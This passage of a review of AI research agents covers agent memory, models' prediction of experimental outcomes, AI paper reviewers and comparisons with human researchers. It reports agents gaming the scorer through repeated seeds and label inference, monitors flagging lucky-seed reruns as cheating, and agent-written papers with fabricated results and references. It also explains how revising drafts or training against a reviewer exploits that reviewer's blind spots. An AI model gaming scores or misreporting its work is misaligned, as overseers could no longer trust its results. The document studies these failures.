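| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Memory helped all five agents early on, but its advantage in the score of the best solution found so far shrank from 24.0 points on a 100-point scale after a quarter of the time to 1.2 at the deadline. Even Sonnet's final gain came largely from a few tasks, since its median gain was only 1.3 points.

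The first column mostly reflects a faster start. An agent scores zero until it submits something valid, which Kimi K3 did after 9.5 minutes with memory and 18.7 without. At a score of about 70, starting 9.2 minutes earlier adds 9.2 ÷ 30 × 70, or about 21 points, which is nearly all of its gain. Reusing working code saves time but didn't generally improve the later search.

Qin and colleagues tested whether the lessons themselves helped by restarting the agents before every task and passing on only written notes, called insight cards, which recorded a claim, its evidence and when it applied. On the four energy tasks, notes from related tasks raised Sonnet's final score by 14.7 points over no notes, and notes from unrelated tasks raised it by 14.9. So the benefit probably didn't come from what the notes said about energy forecasting, though four tasks is a very small sample.

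Relevant notes could also make results worse. On one energy task, the notes described a nearly identical dataset and the best approach so far, a model that corrected a seasonal forecast. Sonnet adopted it and had a valid solution within 9.2 minutes, but with an error of 0.588. With unrelated notes, it took 21.4 minutes, searched more widely and reached an error of 0.543. With no notes, it reached 0.538. Qin and colleagues call this *anchoring* because the old result narrowed the search to a weaker kind of model.

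Opus 5 overcorrected after running out of time on a task without submitting anything. It wrote itself a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes, before any tuning. On the next task it followed the rule, made only two valid attempts and scored 0.978 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The version without memory made eight valid attempts and scored 0.998. Other programs were competing for the machine's resources, which may explain part of the gap.

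Another agent used its notes well in a solar-power task. The notes suggested a daily cycle of 96 time steps, but the agent checked the new data, found a cycle of 288, and kept the general idea but corrected the number. Its error was 0.413, compared with 0.477 when it had unrelated notes. These cases are hand-picked, and most comparisons rest on one pair of runs. The tasks were also too short to test compaction.

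### Research state outside the conversation

*YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) describes a system that keeps records in a central file instead of leaving the agent to decide when to take notes. The file lists each hypothesis, the test it must pass, the result, and where the evidence is, along with a register of failed hypotheses. A second model, GPT-5.2, reads a short digest of this file and the latest output, then decides what happens next. If repairing the code doesn't help, the system revises the hypothesis or goes back to choosing a question. It records why, so later stages can avoid the same approach.

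The system did change course. Over 30 runs, it recorded 86 such escalations after repairs had failed, almost three per run, whereas the six-day agents never restarted their projects. On ten tasks from MLR-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended machine learning research, four language models graded the resulting papers from 1 to 10, with access to code and logs:

| Model doing the research | MLR-Agent | AI Scientist-v2 | YouRA | YouRA without the state file |
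|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.10 | 3.62 | 4.20 | 2.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.62 | 4.28 | 4.45 | 3.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.42 | 3.88 | 5.05 | 4.10 |

MLR-Agent is the benchmark's own reference system. In the last column, each stage got only a short summary of the project's state, much like compaction, and scores fell by about one point. But scores also fell when Woo and colleagues removed the second model, the external tools or the handling of failures, and the drops were too similar to rank. The experiment suggests that the state file helps this system, but it doesn't show that memory is the main thing other systems lack.

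YouRA also had more tools than its rivals, and the systems' token budgets differed. Two independent AI analyses agreed that 27 of its 30 papers used real data, compared with 17 for AI Scientist-v2. But the two systems came out about equal when people checked a sample of the errors that AI judges had flagged, such as fabricated results or citations. Better records didn't make YouRA's papers clearly more truthful, and its best average score was only 5 out of 10.

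### Bigger windows, and what to keep

Larger context windows reduce the number of compactions. A run that compacts 15 times at a threshold of 160,000 tokens produces about 2.4 million tokens, and would need only two compactions at a threshold of 900,000. If an instruction has a 0.95 chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving the whole run rises from 46 to 90 percent. But each summary would have to cover far more text, and Wang and colleagues found that retention fell as conversations grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

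An agent can also act on an outdated version of a fact even though the current one is in its context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents this failure, called *state drift*. A larger context window or better search through old notes can't fix it.

Losing rules looks like the easier problem, because rules are short enough for a scaffold to keep all of them. Wang and colleagues added a program that extracts constraints and stores them separately from the summary, which raised retention above 90 percent without changing the model.

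Deciding which experimental details to keep takes more judgment, because their importance may become clear only later. *KVMem* (2026) states formally that two different histories can produce the same summary, and a model that sees only the summary can't tell them apart. Suppose one agent tests a method carefully and it fails, while another tests it once with a bug in the code and it also fails. If both summaries read "tried the method, no improvement", neither agent can tell whether a second attempt is worthwhile. Recording the settings, the number of seeds and whether the code had reproduced a known result would separate the two cases.

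## Can language models judge experimental results and research quality?

Even a complete record of an experiment has to be interpreted, which includes deciding whether a gain is larger than seed noise and whether the comparison was fair. Researchers also have to predict which of several ideas will work when choosing what to run next, and they have to rate finished papers. A model can do one of these tasks well and another badly, so each needs its own evidence.

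### Reading a result

Part of this judgment is arithmetic. In the invented example of two methods with three seeds each, the new method led by 1.3 points. The standard error of that lead (how much seed noise typically shifts it) is about 2.1 points, so the lead is only about 0.65 standard errors. Researchers usually want a lead of at least 2 standard errors, which here would take about 29 seeds per method.

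A scaffold can do this calculation without the model. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent for aerospace control problems that runs the baseline on several seeds to measure the noise. The agent later reruns its best few configurations on fresh seeds and counts a gain only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin.

Researchers often don't repeat runs to check whether a gain exceeds the variation between them. *SERA* (2026) notes that gains in training coding agents are typically 1 to 3 percent, and that many lie within one standard deviation of the variation between runs. In one of its experiments, one setting did better with two seeds and another did better with the third. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a more extreme case in training computer-use agents. With five seeds, the same recipe produced a particular click at rates of 0.81, 0.24,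 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. The paper's most distinctive claim, which rested on single runs, did not replicate.

Few studies directly test whether agents understand their own results. *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Each task is a small program with four or six on/off options. The agent sees the scores with every option off and with every option on, takes a limited number of further measurements, and then predicts the score of every combination. Ning and colleagues had already run all the combinations, so they could check each prediction.

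The effect of one option often depends on the others. In a document-search task, a change in how the program counts words raised the quality of the results by 0.160 when a second option was off and lowered it by 0.084 when that option was on. An agent that tested the change in only one setting would draw the wrong general conclusion.

On 12 tasks with four options each, the agents could request 8 measurements, so they saw 10 of the 16 combinations. The test compared two DeepSeek models with a standard statistical method fitted to the same measurements. The score measures how well each recovered the options' effects, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the errors are at least as large as the effects. DeepSeek Flash scored 0.147 higher than the statistical method. DeepSeek Pro tied with the statistical method, partly because it failed to submit one of its 12 answers.

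A simple regression picked the best combination in 15 of 22 tasks, but in 13 of those 15 its estimate of at least one effect was off by more than a tenth of the score range. An agent can therefore find the best configuration without understanding why it is best, and a test that rewards only the best score would not detect this.

*WhatWorkedBench* fixes the seed, so its results contain no noise, and it can't test whether an agent can tell a real gain from a lucky one. The main evidence on that still comes from logs of what agents do, such as the reruns in InnovationEval and the ideas that weaker models dropped after one bad seed in Prime Intellect's competition.

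How well a result can be checked also depends on the records of how it was produced. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes audit agents that compare a research system's final claims with the log of its run. The audit agents checked 50 claims from each of three systems and were more accurate on DiscoveryAgent, which stores checkpoints and the origin of its results, than on the other two. They caught only 7 of 9 cases of inflated scores from one of the other systems. DiscoveryAgent's developers ran this comparison, and the three sets of claims may have differed in difficulty.

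### Predicting which idea will work

Most early tests of prediction asked a model to pick the better of two ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used 1,585 pairs of methods from conference papers, with at least one method in each pair published after the model's training data ended. GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 52 percent of the time, even with a tool for finding related papers. After training on 6,000 older pairs, it reached 77 percent.

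Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than chance, but they showed each model every pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was correct both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25 percent under this rule. If GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent answers on a fifth of the pairs, it was right on about 65 percent of the rest.

They also asked 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 pairs, with five people on each. The majority vote was right on 48.9 percent of the pairs and the trained system on 64.4 percent, but this difference of seven pairs is too small to establish that the system is better. On unpublished projects, which the model can't have seen in any form, the system scored 63.6 percent.

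Two studies found similar accuracy for models without special training. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 18,438 pairs of machine learning programs and reported 61.5 percent accuracy when the model also received a checked report on the data. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs built from public leaderboards. GPT-5 scored 61.1 percent, and a much smaller model trained on such pairs scored 77.1 percent. The second study left out pairs with nearly equal results, which are often the choices researchers find hard.

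*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models can predict the size of a difference, which picking a winner doesn't require. Three models proposed 288 changes to working programs for eight Kaggle competitions, and an agent carried out each change. The models were asked to make half of the changes improvements and half plausible ideas that would make things worse. Five models then saw the program, its score and the exact change, and predicted the new score. Excluding failed runs left 269 changes.

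| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Direction predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

R² is 1 if the predictions line up perfectly with the outcomes and 0 if they are unrelated. By the team's figures, always guessing "worse" would have been right a little more than half the time, so being right 82 percent of the time takes real skill. But all five models underestimated large effects. Even Opus 5.5 predicted a change only about 60 percent as large as the real one.

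If the scores follow a normal distribution, the idea a model ranks highest achieves on average √R² times the gain of the best idea. For Opus 5.5 that is √0.49, or 70 percent. An agent using it could run only the top-ranked of 16 ideas and expect 70 percent of the gain from running all 16, with a sixteenth of the compute. For Kimi K3 the figure is 36 percent.

These figures may be too favourable for ordinary research. Half of the ideas were meant to fail, which widened the range of outcomes and made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. But the team ran each idea only once, so seed noise probably lowered R² for every model. The experiments were also small, with a limit of 15 minutes per run.

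The models also misjudged some of their own proposals. When asked to propose improvements, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88 percent of the time and Kimi K3 only 52 percent. In a task on identifying dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large weights as a change that would hurt results. Opus 5.5 agreed, but the change clearly improved them.

### Experience helps more than reasoning

A model predicts experimental results much better when it has seen earlier experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 real experiments that had used about 172,000 GPU-hours. The experiments came from nine settings, including training small language models and speeding up a finished model. Claude Opus 5 ranked new experiments by expected gain, and the team scored how well its ranking matched the measured one, where 1 means the same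 order and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Average agreement in five settings |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 without past records | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbour prediction from past records | 0.56 |
| Ridge regression on past records | 0.60 |
| Opus 5 with past records | 0.77 |

The language model did slightly worse on average than two simple statistical methods when only they had records, but it beat both in every setting when it had records too. When it chose 3 of 16 candidates, the records reduced the loss from missing the best one by 58 percent on average.

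Records from other setups helped less, raising agreement from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five training setups. In that test, agreement for the statistical methods fell to 0.36 and 0.25, because the same change can have opposite effects in different setups. For example, one experiment changed the Muon optimizer in a setup that already used it. The nearest-neighbour method predicted a gain because similar changes had helped elsewhere, but the change made the result worse, as Opus 5 had predicted without any records.

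In one setting, Wang and colleagues found that raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level increased agreement from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level increased it to 0.89. An agent that loses track of its earlier experiments, as agents do when a summary leaves them out, therefore loses a large benefit.

Better prediction also improves an agent's final result. In *AI Research Preference Models*, an agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step, and another copy of the model chose which one to run. The average score on AIRS-Bench was 0.684 with random choice, 0.711 with the model choosing, and 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. An agent that could run all 15 without the extra compute being counted, and keep the best on its validation data, would have scored 0.748. Prediction alone therefore achieved about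 42 percent of the possible gain over random choice, and prediction with pilots achieved about 70 percent. The project had the model rank the candidates rather than forecast their scores, because its score forecasts were unreliable.

### What reviewers missed in 117 papers

Ratings of finished papers are harder to check, because no single measurement shows whether a paper is good. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced ResearchArena, which gives an ordinary coding agent short written guidelines and lets it do everything from the idea to the paper. They tested three agents: Claude Code running Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science, eight of them mostly machine learning, which produced 117 papers for about $1,000.

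The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the AI tools that the agents in the shadow evaluations consulted, scored every paper from its text alone. It also scored 200 human papers from ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. The tool doesn't output an accept or reject decision, so the team read each review and decided whether it amounted to an acceptance. Three AI agents also reviewed each of the 117 papers with access to the code, logs and result files.

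| Papers | Score from text alone | Accepted from text alone | Score with code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR | 5.59 | 76% | not tested |
| Human, rejected by ICLR | 5.34 | 52% | not tested |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% | 4.60 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 13% | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% | 3.38 |

Based on the text alone, the Stanford reviewing tool scored Claude Code's papers between rejected and accepted human papers. But its scores for those two human groups differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points when human reviewers scored them.

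Every agent scored lower when reviewers had access to the files, and Claude Code's lead over Codex nearly disappeared. The second group of reviewers also had different instructions, which may explain some of the drop. They could give only even scores and were told to reject a paper outright if its numbers did not match the files. Access probably still matters, because judges that could run the code were also more reliable in AutoResearchEval and the 936-agent study.

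Two members of the team then examined each paper along with its files and all the AI reviews. They focused on faults they could verify and sorted the problems with the experiments into three failure modes: fabricated results, underpowered experiments, and experiments that departed from the plan.

| Problem found by people | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
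| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the question | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The first two rows both count as fabrication, which the team defined broadly. It included settings in the text that differed from those in the code, which could be slips, and results for baselines that the agent never ran. Codex had the fewest such faults, largely because it planned few experiments and often presented its papers as pilot studies. This was honest, but many of the papers had too little evidence to support a conclusion. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with old baselines even when their own papers mentioned newer ones.

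Both kinds of AI reviewer gave credit for honest negative results, which the team says human reviewers would not have counted as a strength. An agent can therefore earn credit from such a reviewer by candidly reporting a small failed experiment.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers would be accepted at a leading conference. Their findings about mismatched numbers are more reliable than this verdict, because anyone can check the numbers against the published files. In its inspection, the team left judgments of novelty to the AI reviewers, which it had found unreliable.

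### Ratings that did not predict success

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, compared a model's ratings of new methods with how well those methods performed. It used seven research competitions from machine learning conferences, such as predicting rainfall from satellite data or making a model forget part of its training data. Agents from 2024 and early 2025 wrote a new method for each competition, and the best agent closed only 9.3 percent of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry.

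OpenAI's o1 model described the idea behind each solution and rated it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including innovativeness. The correlation between the innovativeness ratings and measured performance was −0.06, which is practically zero. The ratings were also more favourable than the results, and showing o1 the code made little difference.

A new idea need not work, so a low correlation with innovativeness doesn't by itself mean the judge was wrong. The correlations were also weak for other qualities, such as validity and rigour. But most of the solutions were poor, and even a good judge has trouble ranking results that vary little. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, although it shows why a novelty rating can't replace an experiment. The reviewers in ResearchArena had an advantage over o1 because they could read the code and also check the paper's numbers against the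 logs and result files.

### Why most accepted drafts can be bad

How much an acceptance means depends on how many good drafts there were to begin with. Suppose 5 percent of an agent's drafts are good, and an AI reviewer passes 70 percent of good drafts and 30 percent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are good and 950 are bad:

good drafts passed = 50 × 0.70 = 35

bad drafts passed = 950 × 0.30 = 285

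share of passed drafts that are good = 35 ÷ (35 + 285) = 11%

The reviewer is clearly better than chance, but only about one in ten drafts it passes is good. If conference acceptance counts as "good", the rates measured for the Stanford tool on ICLR papers, 76 and 52 percent, give an even smaller share.

| Good drafts at the start | Good among those passed, 70/30 reviewer | Good among those passed, 76/52 reviewer |
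|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 7% |
| 32% (ICLR's acceptance rate) | 52% | 41% |
| 50% | 70% | 59% |

This also affects the prediction studies. In a test with pairs of ideas, one idea always wins, so half of the options are good by design. An agent choosing among 20 ideas, only one of which works, is much less likely to pick the right one, even with the same skill.

The 70/30 reviewer could still save people time. A person would read the 320 drafts it accepts and find 35 good ones, instead of reading all 1,000 to find 50.

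Using several reviewers helps if their mistakes are independent. If a draft has to pass four such reviewers, 61 percent of the drafts that pass are good, but only about a quarter of the good drafts pass. Reviewers based on similar models probably make similar mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

### Steering and training with an AI reviewer

An agent that revises its draft until a reviewer passes it can erase most of the reviewer's value. If the revisions change only the wording and each review is an independent draw, a bad draft with a 30 percent chance of passing each review has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in five rounds (1 − 0.7⁵). Nearly every good draft also passes. If 5 percent of the drafts were good at the start, only 6 percent of those that pass are good.

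The reviewer's comments can be more useful than its verdict because the agent can test a specific objection. But the agents in the shadow evaluations mostly answered such objections by narrowing their claims. A scaffold that uses reviews to steer an agent should therefore have the agent answer objections with a new experiment or a corrected number, and limit how often the agent can resubmit.

A reviewer's mistakes matter more in training, because training changes the model to fit the reviewer. In the example, 89 percent of the rewards would go to bad drafts. Training could still work if the mistakes were random, because they would average out and good drafts would earn rewards more than twice as often as bad ones. Systematic mistakes would not average out. Suppose the model can almost always raise a bad draft's chance of passing from 30 to 50 percent by improving the writing. Turning the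 draft into good research would add 40 percentage points, but if the model manages that in only one attempt out of twenty, the expected gain is 2 points. Training would then mostly teach the model to write better, because that earns more reward on average.

Rewards based on measured outcomes are safer. Wen and colleagues suggest using their predictor to train models that generate ideas, and researchers could run experiments to check a sample of its predictions. A paper's overall quality can't be measured this way, although a program can at least check whether the paper's numbers match the result files.

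### How to test a reviewer that rejects almost everything

In ResearchArena, AI reviewers with access to the files scored almost all of the 117 papers below their acceptance threshold. Those low scores may well be correct, but they don't show that the reviewers would recognise good work, and the reviewers never reviewed a human paper. Accuracy is a misleading measure when most drafts are bad. If 95 percent are bad, a reviewer that rejects everything is right 95 percent of the time but is useless because it never finds a good paper. A reviewer that accepts 70 percent of good papers and 30 percent of bad ones is right only 70 percent of the time.

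A conclusive test of whether a language model can judge research quality has to include both good and bad papers. The model would review each paper with its code and data, without knowing who wrote it. The papers' quality should be known from something other than another reviewer's opinion, such as whether independent researchers had reproduced the main result. The papers should also be unpublished, so that the model can't remember them, and similar in style and topic, so that it can't rely on recognising human writing. The results would be the share of good papers and the share of bad papers that the model passed.

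Twenty papers of each kind would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as 70 versus 30 percent, but detecting the Stanford tool's 24-point gap required a larger sample. With 100 papers in each group, the standard error of that gap is about 7 points, so the tool has some ability to tell accepted papers from rejected ones.

A stricter version would use pairs of the same paper, one with a planted fault and one without. A good reviewer would reject only the faulty version, while a merely harsh one would reject both. In the 936-agent study, the referees who read only the text did badly on a small test of this kind.

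If developers use the reviewer to train an agent, they would have to repeat the test on the trained agent's papers, because the agent may have learned which faults the reviewer misses.

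## How do human researchers compare, and how often do they err?

An agent's failure rate, like an AI reviewer's rejections, means little without a human comparison. Nobody knows how many of the 16 or so faults per run in AutoResearchEval a person would also have made. If a competent scientist with four hours and the same instructions would make 14, the agents are doing roughly as well as a person, but if the scientist would make 3, the agents are much worse. Published papers don't provide a fair comparison, because their authors often spent months on them and reviewers had already rejected others.

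### When people take the same test

METR has paid people to attempt many of the tasks it gives to agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same software environment as the agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. They succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts (62 percent) at METR's main collection of tasks. On the longer tasks, they often succeeded less than half the time.

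METR summarises an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long people need) that the agent completes in 50% of attempts. Kwa and colleagues calculated the same measure for the human participants and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. Taken literally, this comparison means that o3 had already overtaken skilled professionals in 2025.

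Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low. Some participants lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruption. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or quit a hard task, because they could earn more by moving on to another. People also stop early when their incentives favour it, much as training may have taught agents to do. METR examined 32 failed runs by o1 and found that the model had abandoned the task prematurely in 16.

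Human performance also depends on who is chosen for the comparison. On a handful of real problems in one of METR's own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One maintainer fixed a problem in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on it and the fix still needed changes. An outside researcher with six days would therefore be a fairer comparison for the agents in the shadow evaluations than the original authors.

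Human data are scarcest for long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its collection that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

### RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison on machine learning work. It collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts at seven problems. In one, the participant receives a language model with scrambled embeddings and must recover as much of its performance as possible. In another, the participant must predict the best balance between a network's size and its training time, using only much smaller training runs.

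Experts scored above zero in 82 percent of the 71 attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24 percent (about 17). About 13 attempts ended at zero after a full working day. An agent that failed to match the reference three times out of four would have done about as well as these experts.

Wijk and colleagues compared human experts with the best agents of late 2024 at different time budgets. With 2 hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At 8 hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

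The 32-hour human result is the best of four separate 8-hour expert attempts, not the work of one person who spent 32 hours on a problem. By the best-of-k formula, the best of four independent attempts is about 1.03 standard deviations above average. Different experts' approaches probably also vary more than repeated runs of one agent do, which would make extra human attempts more valuable, so part of the human advantage at 32 hours may come from this variety.

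Agents have improved greatly since then. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page uses run logs released by METR to report the share of each model's runs that reached a fixed threshold. METR sets that threshold at the average score of the human attempts that lasted 7 to 9 hours.

| Model | Runs that reached the human average |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
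| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

If the human scores were spread evenly around their average, a typical expert would reach the threshold about half the time. On that assumption, Opus 4.5 was roughly as reliable as an expert given a working day, and Opus 4.6 was clearly more reliable. An agent that barely beats the average expert and one that beats the best expert both pass the threshold, so it leaves little room to measure anything stronger than Opus 4.6.

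A threshold also hides a model's overlap with the weaker experts. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that the model did about as well in eight hours as an expert at the 24th percentile, yet it scored 0 percent because it never reached the threshold in the logs.

The human scores are also dated. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores, but only those available in 2024. People with current tools would probably score higher.

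### Nine agents against two researchers

In 2026, agents beat a human baseline on a research problem from AI safety. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak model labels examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chat replies, and often gets them wrong. The strong model trains on those labels, and the method should help it become better than its teacher. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

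gap recovered = (trained model − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on held-out chat data. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The agents shared findings through a forum and worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

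The conditions favoured the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned known methods and didn't try to invent new ones, so 0.23 is a baseline and a poor measure of what two people could achieve. The agents had some human help in choosing a direction, as each received a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, they settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

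The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by trying many random seeds, keeping the model that happened to score best, and using it to train the next one. Others changed a single answer, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from the change in score. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries.

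The best method also worked on new kinds of data, recovering 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still double the human baseline. But when the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested at that scale. Anthropic also stresses that the problem it chose is unusually well suited to automation because it has one objective score.

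### Agents against 28 researchers' ideas

A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, involved more people. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small language models out of bad habits such as flattery and deception. For each habit, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

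Twenty-eight human researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten habits. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the habits. They had up to eight hours per idea to write down a training method, and the team implemented it and trained the model with three seeds. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven habits, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

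Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test their ideas and improve them. This was a serious handicap because a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. For each benchmark, the team measured what fraction of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 0.4 of the distance on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 0.27, but the geometric mean is zero. The agents saw such results and could work on the third benchmark, but the researchers never saw theirs. On three of the seven habits, no human idea scored above zero while also preserving the model's general abilities.

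The agents also had far more attempts: their result is the best of roughly 150 methods per habit, while people supplied about four. Even if the quality of both groups' methods followed the same distribution, the best of 150 independent attempts would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations (2.65 − 1.03). The actual advantage from extra attempts is smaller because the agents' methods resembled each other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and that their volunteers may not represent the strongest researchers in the field.

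In a better-matched test, 30 agent runs started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own. The two groups reached similar scores. Language models also rated the ideas as similarly novel, giving the agents' winning methods 39 and 42 out of 100 on two habits and the human ideas 36 and 41. These ratings are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that people asked to come up with an idea in one working day produce something much more original than agents do.

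A monitoring system flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) as cheating, mostly because the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a lucky score. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often people would do this with the same access to the scorer.

### Errors in published papers

Published human research also contains many mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 papers from the leading conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. It looked only for errors with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. A second call to the model reviewed each suspected error to filter out false alarms.

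The checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2 percent of papers. Most of the mistakes were minor. It found a potentially serious mistake, one that might change a result or its interpretation, in 24 percent of ICLR papers, 31 percent of NeurIPS papers and 36 percent of TMLR papers. More than half of all mistakes were in mathematics.

Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60 percent of them. If both rates hold across the whole collection, the real average is

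4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.4 mistakes per paper

The estimate is rough because the planted errors may have been easier or harder to find than real ones, and because the people who built the checker also confirmed the mistakes it flagged. The number of mistakes found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the increase, since the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages.

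These figures aren't comparable to the 16 faults per agent run in AutoResearchEval. The AutoResearchEval judge had a quota of faults to find, could execute the code, and counted bad experimental design as a fault. The GPT-5 checker read only the paper, so it couldn't check whether the results would reproduce or whether test data had leaked into training. It was also told to ignore experimental design choices, including weak baselines and too few seeds.

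Indirect evidence suggests that published baselines are often easy to beat. In *Automating ML for Science*, on each of 20 scientific benchmarks, at least one of four agents beat the published baseline, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the baselines by 10.4 percent on average. On a benchmark for detecting cones in images of Mars, it replaced one standard detection program with another, and the score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. The benchmarks' creators may not have meant their baselines to be hard to beat, so these results don't show how often researchers choose a weak baseline to make a new method look better.

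Evidence on errors from using too few seeds is similarly patchy. The main claim of the computer-use study did not hold up when its developers went from one seed to five, but this one example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

### When two committees review the same papers

Human reviewers also disagree about quality. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers had two separate committees review the same submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

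The two figures are consistent if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers. Out of 100 submissions, each would accept 25, and both would accept the same 12 or 13. Each would also accept 12 or 13 that the other rejected, for a total of about 25 disagreements. Committees that accepted papers at random would agree on only about 6 acceptances and disagree on 37 or 38 papers. Reviewers can therefore tell good papers from bad ones to some extent, but many decisions depend on luck.

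ICLR 2025 rejected 68 percent of submissions. At that rate, two human papers would both be rejected about 46 percent of the time, so two rejections of agent papers would be unremarkable on their own. The specific flaws that the experts described are stronger evidence against the papers from the six-day runs.

### Which failures people share

Several of the agents' failures are familiar from human research, though few have a human rate measured under matching conditions.

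| Agent failure | Evidence about people | Human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | METR's participants quit or guessed when it paid to move on | Overall failures counted, but not early stopping |
| Factual and mathematical errors | Common in published papers | About 4.7 detected per paper |
| Unoriginal ideas | People's one-day ideas rated about as novel as agents' | Only AI ratings, for ideas proposed without experiments |
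| Paper contradicts its code | The GPT-5 checker did not read code | Not measured in ResearchArena, which inspected only agents' files |
| Claiming to have read unopened files | OverclaimBench tested only models | Not measured |
| Reporting a conclusion despite a serious known flaw | No matched test | Not measured in AutoResearchEval |

The last failure is probably the least typical of human researchers. They sometimes publish work with a weakness they know about, but a person who had called a baseline "almost certainly broken", as the agent in the energy-forecasting run did, would usually retrain it or drop the comparison. A dishonest one would delete the remark. Human authors, unlike agents, also have reputations to lose. Without a human rate to compare against, this contrast is a judgment.

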